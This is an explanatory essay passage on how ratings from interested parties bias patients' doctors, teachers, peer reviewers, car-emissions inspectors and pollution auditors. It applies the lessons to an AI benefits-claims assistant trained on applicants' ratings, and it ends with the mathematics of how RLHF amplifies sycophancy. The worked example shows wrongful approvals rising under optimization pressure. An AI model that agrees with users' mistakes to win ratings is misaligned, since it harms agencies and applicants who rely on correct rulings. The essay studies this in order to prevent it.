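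Professional norms can counter the pressure to prescribe for good ratings. Clinicians in the later telemedicine study also received a star rating right after each visit, yet they prescribed antibiotics in only about 15% of the rated visits. For colds, their rate was almost 75% below published telehealth rates. They had training and guidelines, and presumably cared about drug resistance. This limits what we can learn about AI training from doctors. A doctor can resist a real incentive or overreact to one that barely exists, whereas training adjusts a policy according to the scores it actually receives.

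Researchers have also studied whether satisfied patients are better off. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed a national sample of American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had a 26% higher risk of death. Critics of linking pay to patient satisfaction often cite the study to warn that pleasing patients leads to more deaths.

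The study isn't strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Its satisfaction scale consisted mostly of questions about whether doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and took enough time. Doctors can do all of these without writing a needless prescription. People who are close to death may also get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it. The researchers did adjust for health, and because sicker people are generally less satisfied, any remaining differences in health would tend to hide the link they found. But nobody can randomly assign patients to be satisfied, as *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* notes, so studies of this kind can only show associations.

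Most of those associations are favourable. The same primer cites Doyle and colleagues' review of 55 studies, in which 77% of results linked better patient experience to safer or more effective care and under 1% linked it to worse care. (Those must be percentages of individual findings, because one study out of 55 would be nearly 2%.) Patients' ratings can therefore be informative about medical care in general but misleading about the visits in which a doctor ought to say no.

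### Taking the pain questions out of the payment formula

In July 2016, CMS proposed to stop counting the three pain questions when it calculated hospitals' payments, according to AHA (2016), the American hospitals' trade association. CMS adopted the change on 1 November 2016, effective from the 2018 fiscal year, which began in October 2017. Doctors had complained that the questions pushed them to prescribe opioids. CMS (2016) answered that it knew of no scientific studies linking scores on those questions to opioid prescribing, but was removing them "in an abundance of caution". In its press release, CMS said it aimed to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel to overprescribe.

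There was some weak evidence of a link. A study of Medicare patients found that hospitals with better pain scores had higher rates of new opioid use after discharge, according to the AHA, but it could not establish whether those prescriptions were inappropriate. CMS still risked little by acting before the question was settled, because it kept asking patients the questions and publishing their answers. A hospital that left patients in agony would still look bad in public. An AI developer can similarly track a satisfaction score on its dashboard without including it in the reward.

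CMS also rewrote the questions. The old ones asked how often the patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. From January 2018, the survey instead asked how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation. This shifted the focus from the result to what staff did. Within months, some hospitals and doctors warned that the new wording could create the same pressure, and CMS proposed to drop it too, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2018). Hospitals stopped asking about pain in the survey for patients discharged from October 2019. HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, reported that Congress took up a bill to bar such questions from 2020 unless they also covered the risks of opioids and alternatives to them.

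It is hard to say whether any of this reduced prescribing, because the payment change reached all the hospitals in the programme at once and other pressures arrived at about the same time. The CDC had issued an opioid guideline in 2016, and that August the Surgeon General wrote to every American physician asking for fewer opioid prescriptions. A fall in prescribing after 2017 would therefore not show that the payment formula caused it. A better test would compare prescribing before and after the change at hospitals in the programme and at the small rural hospitals that Medicare pays under different rules.

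*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) offers limited evidence on the different question of whether a hospital's satisfaction scores fall when it prescribes less. A New York hospital system cut opioids after hip surgery as a matter of policy, and its satisfaction scores did not change. Only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the cut, so the study could have missed a moderate drop.

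Even if the pain questions did cause harm, refusals can still lower a hospital's score after those questions are removed. Jerant and colleagues found the 20-point losses on general questions about the doctor, and the benefit surveys also suggested that people's overall feelings affect their answers about particular parts of a service. A patient who didn't get the painkiller she wanted can still give the hospital a low overall rating, and CMS kept that rating in the formula. A thumbs button gives a developer even less information, because it collects only a single rating.

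## Teachers and peer reviewers scored by the people they grade

Teachers grade students, and at most universities the students then rate the teachers. A student who gets a low grade has been ruled against, so their rating of the teacher may not be impartial. Universities can check these ratings in a way that hospitals mostly can't, because students go on to other courses where different teachers test what they learned. If high ratings reflect good teaching, the students of highly rated professors should do better in those later courses.

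### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, made this check with records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. At most universities, students choose their professors, so if hard-working students seek out a popular professor, they will do well later whatever she teaches them. At the Academy, the registrar assigns students to sections of about 20, placing women and recruited athletes first but assigning students at random within each group. Carrell and West compared the real sections with thousands of simulated ones and found almost no sign that any type of professor got more able students.

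Everyone who teaches introductory calculus there follows the same syllabus and gives the same exam. The professors divide the marking by question, so one marks the first question for every student in the course and another marks the second. No professor sets quizzes or homework that count only for her own students, so a generous professor has almost no way to raise their grades.

Every student, even one who plans to major in the humanities, must then take courses that build on calculus, including statistics, physics and aeronautics. A student who did badly in calculus therefore can't avoid the later tests.

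Carrell and West separately estimated each calculus professor's effect on her students' results in calculus and in the later courses. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation above average raised her students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, about 0.6% of the points in the calculus course. They then compared both effects with the professor's average student ratings. The table gives the difference in each effect, in standard deviations, for a professor whom students rated one point higher.

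| What students rated | Effect on calculus results | Effect on later results |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Questions and problems the instructor raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Instructor's knowledge | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Instructor's effectiveness in helping them learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

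Students of highly rated professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings. Students also reported learning more from professors who prepared them less well for those courses. They may have judged their learning by how ready they felt for the exam, the only test they had faced by then.

All the professors saw the exam in advance. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced professors kept to the material on it, while experienced ones taught more broadly. This fits their finding that students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Students may also have picked up poor study habits in a course that trained them for one exam.

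The negative figures are less certain than the positive ones. All six positive associations were statistically significant at the 5% level, but only three of the negative ones were. The negative figures also come from calculus alone. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West wrote only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later results.

Other studies mostly agree. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) examined Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ratings. Teachers made more difference there, and the later results of the best and worst teachers' students differed by about 43% of a standard deviation. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*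 (Stroebe, 2020) reviews six studies that used later courses as the test, including these two. In five of them higher ratings went with worse later results, and the sixth found no link. So a high rating is poor evidence of lasting learning, and in some courses it may be evidence against it.

Preparing students well for an exam doesn't necessarily harm them. Carrell and West's direct estimate of the link between a professor's effects on current and later scores was slightly negative, but it could easily be zero. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, by Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, also studied randomly assigned instructors and found that those who raised scores on a common exam raised later results too. Its findings on popularity were closer to Carrell and West's, with instructors whom students liked and considered easy doing particular harm to later performance.

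### Whether good grades buy good ratings

Most professors, unlike those who teach calculus at the Academy, grade their own students' work and can decide how generously to grade it. Stroebe argues that student ratings encourage generous grading. Many students want good grades for little work, and they give higher ratings to teachers who offer that. Universities use the ratings to decide on promotions and pay, so teachers have a reason to ask less of students and grade them more generously.

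Some of his best evidence comes from Wellesley College in Massachusetts, which capped average grades at B+ in introductory and intermediate courses. The cap mostly affected the humanities and social sciences, because science departments already graded more strictly. Grades fell, and the share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5%. At a state university that capped grades in required business courses, a cap of 2.8 on the four-point scale lowered course ratings, while a cap of 3.2 had a much smaller effect. Professors may also have changed their courses in response to the caps, but they probably didn't all begin to teach worse.

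In 1997, Anthony Greenwald and Gerald Gillmore asked students to rate the legibility of the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of her voice and the quality of the classroom. Within the same class, students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings, although they were all rating the same teacher and room.

The evidence that teachers respond by lowering their standards is weaker. In a small survey at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse in 1980, 22% of teachers said they had cut material because of student ratings, and 38% said they had made their courses easier. At another American university, teachers without tenure gave grades about half a point higher than tenured colleagues did. Untenured teachers have more to lose from bad ratings, but they may also teach different courses. Stroebe blames ratings for much of the rise in American grades since the 1980s. However, grades also rose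 steeply in the 1960s, and only 29% of colleges were collecting ratings by 1973.

The link between grades and ratings could also have an innocent explanation. A good teacher helps her students learn, so they earn higher grades and rate her highly for teaching them well. This is hard to rule out at an ordinary university, because more able students may pick better teachers and each teacher sets her own standards.

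Random assignment and joint marking remove both of these complications at the Academy, because professors there could not attract better students or hand out easier grades. Professors whose students did well in calculus still got higher ratings, as the innocent explanation predicts. But Carrell and West found that professors whose students did well in later courses got lower ratings, which is the opposite of what it predicts. The explanation therefore holds at the Academy only if good teaching means preparing students for the exam in the current course.

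The registrar assigned students to professors at random but could not randomly assign the professors' popularity or teaching style, so some other trait of popular professors might explain why their students did worse later. Students also don't always reward good exam preparation with higher ratings. Stroebe describes a study of 1,177 course sections at a French university, where first-year students could not choose their section and almost all of them filled in the ratings. The correlation between a section's ratings and its final exam results was only 0.04.

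### Students who know their grades

Cho, Baek and Cho (2015), in *Why do good performing students highly rate their instructors?*, studied a college where chance determined which students saw their grades before rating their teachers. This made the effect of a grade easier to isolate. Students who learned that they had done better than they expected gave higher ratings, and those who learned that they had done worse gave lower ones. The teaching was already over, so the news could not have changed its quality.

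Students also compare themselves with each other. *Does more accurate knowledge of course grade impact teaching evaluation?* (Cho and Cho, 2017) separated the effect of beating one's own past grades from the effect of beating one's classmates. The comparison with classmates tended to matter more once students knew their exact grades.

If students care about how they rank, raising everyone's grades won't stop them from marking lecturers down. During the pandemic, South Korean universities moved their exams online and grades went up. *Low-scoring students penalise lecturers despite grade inflation* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports on a study of more than 125,000 evaluations at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul. Higher grades made students somewhat less likely to mark lecturers down, but students whose grades rose less than their classmates' still did so, and the two effects cancelled out.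 The researchers call these low ratings "retaliatory", although some students may have sincerely believed they had been taught badly.

Fair treatment by the teacher may soften the effect. In *Fair classroom practices disarm threat of evaluation retaliation against teachers*, McMurray reports that researchers at Washington State University argue that instructors needn't fear revenge in the ratings if students see their classroom practices as fair. This agrees with research on procedural justice, though a student's view of what was fair may itself depend on her grade.

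A university could compare each rating only with those of students who got the same grade, much like the separate scores for approved and refused benefit applicants. But if good teaching raises grades, this would also take away some of the credit a good teacher deserves. A common exam that colleagues mark would help, because it shows whether a teacher's students earned their high grades.

Stroebe would show the ratings only to the teacher and have senior colleagues assess course materials and recorded lectures for promotion decisions. Times Higher Education reports that Joonmo Cho, who worked on all three Korean studies, similarly wants universities to use student opinions to improve courses, not to decide whom to hire or keep. In 2018 an arbitrator ordered Ryerson University in Canada to stop using student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions.

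### Scientists who rate the reviews of their own papers

Researchers face a similar conflict when a journal or conference judges their work. In peer review, other researchers read a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend whether to accept it. Some conferences have considered asking authors to rate these reviews, partly because authors can easily tell whether a reviewer understood their paper, but authors also want their papers accepted.

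Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, measured how much a rater's stake in a review affected the rating at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They collected 24,638 ratings of reviews, on a seven-point scale, from raters including authors, other reviewers of the same paper, the meta-reviewers who oversee a group of papers, and outside researchers with relevant expertise. Authors clearly gave higher ratings to reviews that praised their papers, while other raters' scores showed no strong relationship with how favourable the review was.

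Reviews that recommend acceptance might be better, so the researchers compared pairs of reviews. Each pair consisted of two reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, with one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review could be at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two had to be within one point.

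This left 418 pairs. On average, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher. If we count ties as half, they preferred it in 82% of the pairs. This comparison comes closest so far to isolating the effect of the outcome, because the same person rated both reviews and independent raters thought them about equally good.

Some of the 1.41 points may still reflect real differences in review quality. The matching allowed independent ratings to differ by up to a point, so the favourable reviews could have been slightly better on average. An author, who knows the paper best, may also notice errors in a hostile review that outsiders miss, but outsiders would have to miss a lot of errors to explain all 1.41 points.

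The bias remained when authors answered more specific questions about whether each review showed understanding, covered everything it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. On these five-point scales, favourable reviews scored 0.97 to 1.28 points higher.

The authors' ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the decision on the paper, so the bias doesn't depend on a wish to bargain or to punish. Goldberg and colleagues note that people might take more care if their ratings had consequences, but might also become dishonest. The participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study, so they may not be typical.

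### Reviews padded with useless text

The same researchers ran an experiment that exposed a weakness in independent raters. They took ten reviews and made a longer version of each without adding information, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers who had not handled these papers to read either the short or the long version.

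The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Padding raised the coverage score most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the longer versions covered nothing new. Meta-reviewers seemed slightly less swayed by the padding than ordinary reviewers, but they also preferred the longer versions.

These raters had no stake in the papers, so replacing raters who have a stake in the outcome with independent ones would remove the preference for good news but not the one for length. Goldberg and colleagues point out that language models also favour long answers when they act as judges, so models trained on their ratings can become wordy. In the claims example, a reward model with this flaw might score a correct denial higher if the assistant explains the savings limit three times.

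When two people independently rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

### Rating the review before seeing the verdict

If authors react to the verdict, a conference could ask for their ratings before revealing it. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose releasing each review in two parts. The author would first see the summary of the paper, its strengths and the reviewer's questions. She would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. She would then see the weaknesses and the overall score, but could no longer change her rating.

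The meta-reviewer would see the author's rating and the reviewer's average across several papers. Reviewers with high averages could earn badges for their academic profiles, while those with consistently low averages might lose the right to review or submit papers. Kim and colleagues cite the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found as a reason for the two stages. They cite the results on padding as a reason to limit the length of the first part.

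The proposal should weaken the outcome effect, because an author can't punish a reviewer for a score she hasn't seen. The Korean finding that comparison with classmates matters more after students see their exact grades supports this. But people often guess the result. Students usually have a fair idea of their grade before the exam, and an author who reads two lukewarm lines of strengths followed by six sceptical questions can probably tell that her score is low. She would then have a motive to rate the reviewer badly, since her rating goes to the person who decides on her paper.

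The proposal also leaves the most important part of an unfavourable review unrated. A reviewer could summarize the paper accurately, ask sensible questions and then reject it for a flaw that doesn't exist. The author would discover this only after rating the review. She might object in the discussion that follows, but the reviewer would keep the good score.

Reviewers might also write overly positive reviews to earn rewards. Jaeho Kim acknowledges a "strong potential for gaming" of this kind in an AIhub interview, *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025). Kim and colleagues want badges to reward thoroughness and finding serious problems, but authors would not see the list of problems before rating. The proposal also exempts reviewers of very weak papers, who may struggle to find strengths to list, so someone would have to decide which papers are that weak.

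A claims assistant could borrow part of the idea. Before ruling, it could list the facts it would use, such as £8,000 in one account and £6,000 in another, and ask the applicant to confirm them. If it had counted one account twice, she could say so before knowing the decision. But her answer would not show whether the assistant then applied the limit correctly, and an applicant who knew the limit might have reason to dispute an accurate figure. AI researchers have also tried the opposite timing, delaying the rating until the consequences of an answer are clear.

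No conference appears to have tried the two-stage release. Kim and colleagues suggested testing it first in workshops or small conference tracks, and they expected many reviewers to dislike it. Conferences have mostly turned to raters other than the authors being reviewed. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers because meta-reviewers had flagged an author on each paper as a highly irresponsible reviewer.

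*Refining the Review Cycle*, from NeurIPS, explains that the conference introduced a similar threat that year. NeurIPS also required reviewers who had submitted papers to hand in their reviews before they could read the reviews of their own work. The stated aim was punctuality, but the rule also stopped reviewers from judging other papers more harshly because their own had received bad reviews.

ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for conferences on language technology, is testing a tool that flags possible faults in reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that the presence or absence of flags doesn't necessarily show whether a review is good. Unlike authors who rate their reviewers, the tool has no paper under review, but that alone doesn't make its flags a reliable measure of review quality.

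Since 2023, the machine-learning conference ICML has studied what happens when authors with several submissions rank them by quality, and it used the results to design a policy for 2026. An author may want all her papers accepted, but she can't rank them all first. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, honest ranking serves the author best, and organizers can then use the rankings to correct noisy review scores. This method doesn't carry over to an applicant with a single benefit claim, who has nothing comparable to rank.

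## Inspectors and auditors chosen and paid by those they inspect

Students and authors rate the people who judge them by filling in a form. Car owners and factories often choose and pay their inspector, and can choose a different one next year. An inspector who fails a car may lose a customer, and that risk can influence the inspector as a rating would. These cases also have an advantage for research, because someone can measure a factory's waste water again and check whether the first report was true.

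### Emissions tests in New York State

New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to carry them out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by being more willing to pass their cars. Those customers can be worth far more than the test fee, since the owner of an ageing car may spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

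*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The facilities passed 93% of the cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Only 42% of all cars came back, so facilities also lost many customers whose cars had passed.

Cars passed more often at facilities with more rivals nearby. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after controls for neighbourhood, make, model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars fail, that is about one fewer failure in every 80. The first rival seemed to make about three times as much difference. Bennett and colleagues estimate that there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests if no facility had had a rival within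 two blocks.

Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and so had no customers to lose. This suggests that competition for customers matters, though garages also cluster in busy places, where cars might differ or mechanics might learn tricks from each other. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch garages. It raised pass rates more at new garages, which had customers to win, than at established ones.

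The researchers also looked for signs that mechanics were erasing fault codes from the car's computer before the test could read them. Erasing the codes also resets the car's self-checks, and a car fails if too many of these are incomplete. The limit was two incomplete checks for models from 1996 to 2000 and one for later models, so it was easier to cheat this way with the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

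This points to cheating, though older cars also fail more often, so a garage has more failures to turn into passes. A garage without rivals might also fail sound cars to sell repairs, in which case competition would make some results more honest. Bennett and colleagues doubt that failing sound cars would be profitable, because owners can retest elsewhere or get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs. They acknowledge that their results do not definitively show cause and effect.

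The effect of a nearby rival is small compared with the cheating other researchers have found. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Counting garages within two blocks probably captures only a little of the pressure to pass cars, because drivers can go further than that and even an isolated garage wants to keep its customers.

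### A stricter limit that many cars met overnight

A change in New York's rules gives a better idea of the scale. On 1 April 2003, the state lowered its emission limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in and around New York City. For cars built between 1983 and 1990, the main hydrocarbon limit fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile. Cars between the old and new limits should have begun to fail. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) compared each car's first reported test in the three months before the change and the three months after.

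| Emissions of cars built 1983–1990 | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough for the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Low enough only for the old limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Too high for either | 14.7% | 15.0% |

The middle group shrank by 59%, and nearly all of the missing cars appeared in the group that met the new limits. So more than half of the cars that should have failed under the stricter limits passed anyway.

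Early repairs by owners are unlikely to explain the shift, because it appeared in the first business hour of 1 April. Repairs take days to arrange and would have spread the change over weeks. Owners also had little reason to pay for repairs in advance, because the retest was free if a car failed and was then repaired. They did not rush to have older cars tested in March either.

Inspectors, on the other hand, could act at once, because the rules let them abort a test twice without reporting it. An inspector who saw that a car was about to fail could stop, change something and start again. Many of the additional passes had very low emissions, which minor adjustments would not explain. Pierce and Snyder suspect that some inspectors tested a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

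The data cannot identify any single faked test, but it is hard to think of an honest explanation for such an abrupt change. Garages seem to have been lenient to keep customers, who may never have had to ask for it. Corrupt individual inspectors don't seem to be the main cause. Inspectors earn an hourly wage, undercover investigators rarely found them taking bribes, and when inspectors changed jobs, their pass rates moved towards their new employer's.

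### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Studies of garages show how inspectors behave when the people they inspect are also their customers, but they can't show how the same inspectors would behave otherwise. Economists tested that with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. So auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

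Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the Board on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before.

Under the new system, a factory had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor was paid from a central pool of money the researchers had raised. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit.

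Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that checks would happen but not where. The colleges did not audit factories of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors for these clients.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

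### What auditors and factories did

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The problem was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 7% of readings as over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the colleges found only 19% there.

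The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements, so some dishonesty remained.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories the researchers assigned to them than at factories that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory couldn't reward them for a good report and someone might check their readings.

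About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the research network that several of the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The size of the reduction is also uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped these readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the readings are genuine, since those factories had a record of violations.

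The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. This fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories had reason to fear an honest report only if it would lead to a serious penalty.

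### Which change did the work

Every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy pay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, it would not cover the cost of the measurements. And if factories still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would get more work, even with some checks.

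Paying auditors for accuracy is the easiest part of the reform to assess, because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at factories under the reform was already higher in the first year, so the other changes had some effect on their own. At the start of the second year, it rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This is good evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but it isn't experimental, since something else could have changed at the same time.

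The evidence that the repeat checks improved reporting is weaker. An audit firm reported more accurately at factories under the old system after one of its clients there was unexpectedly checked, presumably because it realised that checks could happen there too. The higher fee alone probably had little effect. Firms working under both systems could have spent the extra income on better measurements at all their factories, yet they reported differently in the two groups.

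Random assignment and central payment stopped factories from rewarding auditors, but the researchers have no separate estimate for each change. Their experiment shows that the two changes together work when someone also checks the readings. It doesn't show how much the changes or the checks would achieve alone.

### Taking the reward out of the factory's hands

Under the reform in Gujarat, a factory manager could still resent a strict auditor, but his resentment no longer affected the auditor's fee or next assignment. Several corrections in medicine, education and peer review instead try to get a fairer opinion from the interested party, for example by rewording a question about pain or asking an author to rate a review before she sees the verdict. The Gujarat reform is the first of these corrections to be tested in a randomized experiment that measured both the accuracy of the rulings and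 the harm they were meant to prevent.

For the claims assistant, the equivalent would be to remove applicants' ratings from the reward, have independent raters decide a random sample of claims again, and reward the assistant for agreeing with them. The sample would include approvals. In Gujarat the false reports favored the factories, so checking only the reports that factories complained about would have missed them.

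The comparison has limits. Auditors knew that any reading might be among the 20% checked, so the checks could influence the other 80% too. To influence a model, the reviewers' findings would have to enter the reward, either directly or through a reward model trained on them. The second opinion must also be reliable. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant by a standard procedure, and two reviewers can add up an applicant's savings, but the reviewers may well disagree about whether her illness prevents her from working.

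Taking away the choice of inspector also removes a protection. According to Bennett and colleagues, California's regulator notes that drivers seek a second opinion when a garage wrongly fails their car. A factory with an assigned auditor can't do that, so it needs someone to catch readings that are too high as well as too low. Similarly, an agency that stopped training its AI on applicants' ratings would still need to let applicants appeal.

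Repeat checks needn't be prohibitively expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### The reform outside the experiment

In 2012 the Board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic experts. The new rules took effect only in January 2015, because a court had created the audit system and had to agree to any change. J-PAL's announcement at the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the guidelines required random assignment and double-checking. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory. The factories pay for the audits again,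 but at a fixed price.

The Board did not introduce the repeat checks. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves and nobody was rechecking measurements on site. A former official said that the Board had adopted the few suggestions that were practical and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held the checks back.

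Gujarat thus adopted the two changes for which the researchers had no separate evidence and left out the checks, which it would also need in order to pay auditors for accuracy. An auditor who receives a fixed fee and expects no check can still save money by making up readings, or take a bribe from the factory. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for false reports under the statewide scheme, so we can't assume that the 80% reduction carried over.

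Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing, according to 3ie. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a system of third-party auditors to reform, and as of 2019 the national rules required factories only to certify their own compliance.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors to projects and let the government ban auditors for falsifying data, which counts as misconduct. But the rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines, and auditors' duties still include audits that a project's owner assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.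 If the guidelines let owners negotiate fees with their auditors, an owner could again reward a favourable report, even without having chosen the auditor.

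## A mathematical account of when training on ratings makes unwelcome answers rarer

Researchers can only estimate how lenient a garage will be to keep a customer, but they can say more about an AI model because the developer chooses the rule by which scores change its answers, and the rule's consequences can be worked out with algebra. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Their results apply to the claims assistant because, if it approves an applicant who has £14,000 and wrongly believes that she qualifies, it is agreeing with her mistake.

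### From comparisons to scores

When people compare answers in pairs, the reward model has to turn their choices into a score for each answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

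Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. Training searches for the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

The formula also converts a preference rate into a lead. In the NeurIPS study, authors preferred the favourable of two similar reviews in 82% of pairs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.5.

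With unpaired thumbs ratings, the score can simply be the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. What follows applies to scores of either kind.

### From scores to answers

The developer wants high scores without letting the policy drift too far from the base policy, meaning the model as it was before this stage of training. Shapira and colleagues use the standard way of combining the two aims, which is to maximize

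average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β is the optimization pressure. The larger β is, the more the reward counts relative to the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

The policy that maximizes this quantity has an exact form. Write π₀(y) for the base policy's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) for the probability after training:

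π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose the claims assistant's base policy wrongly approves 10% of ineligible claims and correctly denies the other 90%. Let an approval earn a reward of 0.86 and a denial 0.61, the satisfaction rates of successful and refused claimants in the 2012 British survey. This is only an illustration, since a survey percentage is not a reward and a real reward model could produce a much larger or smaller gap. At β = 4, the factor is e^3.44, or 31.2, for an approval and e^2.44, or 11.5, for a denial. The new chance of a wrongful approval is

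(0.10 × 31.2) / (0.10 × 31.2 + 0.90 × 11.5) = 23%

At β = 10 the same calculation gives 58%. The policy doesn't reach 100% at β = 4 because always approving would raise the reward to 0.86 but add a penalty of 0.58 for moving so far from the base policy.

The same reward also affects eligible applicants. Assume that the base policy wrongly denies 10% of them, that their approvals and denials earn the same rewards as before, and that they make up half of all applicants.

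| Optimization pressure | Ineligible applicants wrongly approved | Eligible applicants wrongly denied | All rulings that are wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.735 |
| β = 4 | 23% | 4% | 14% | 0.759 |
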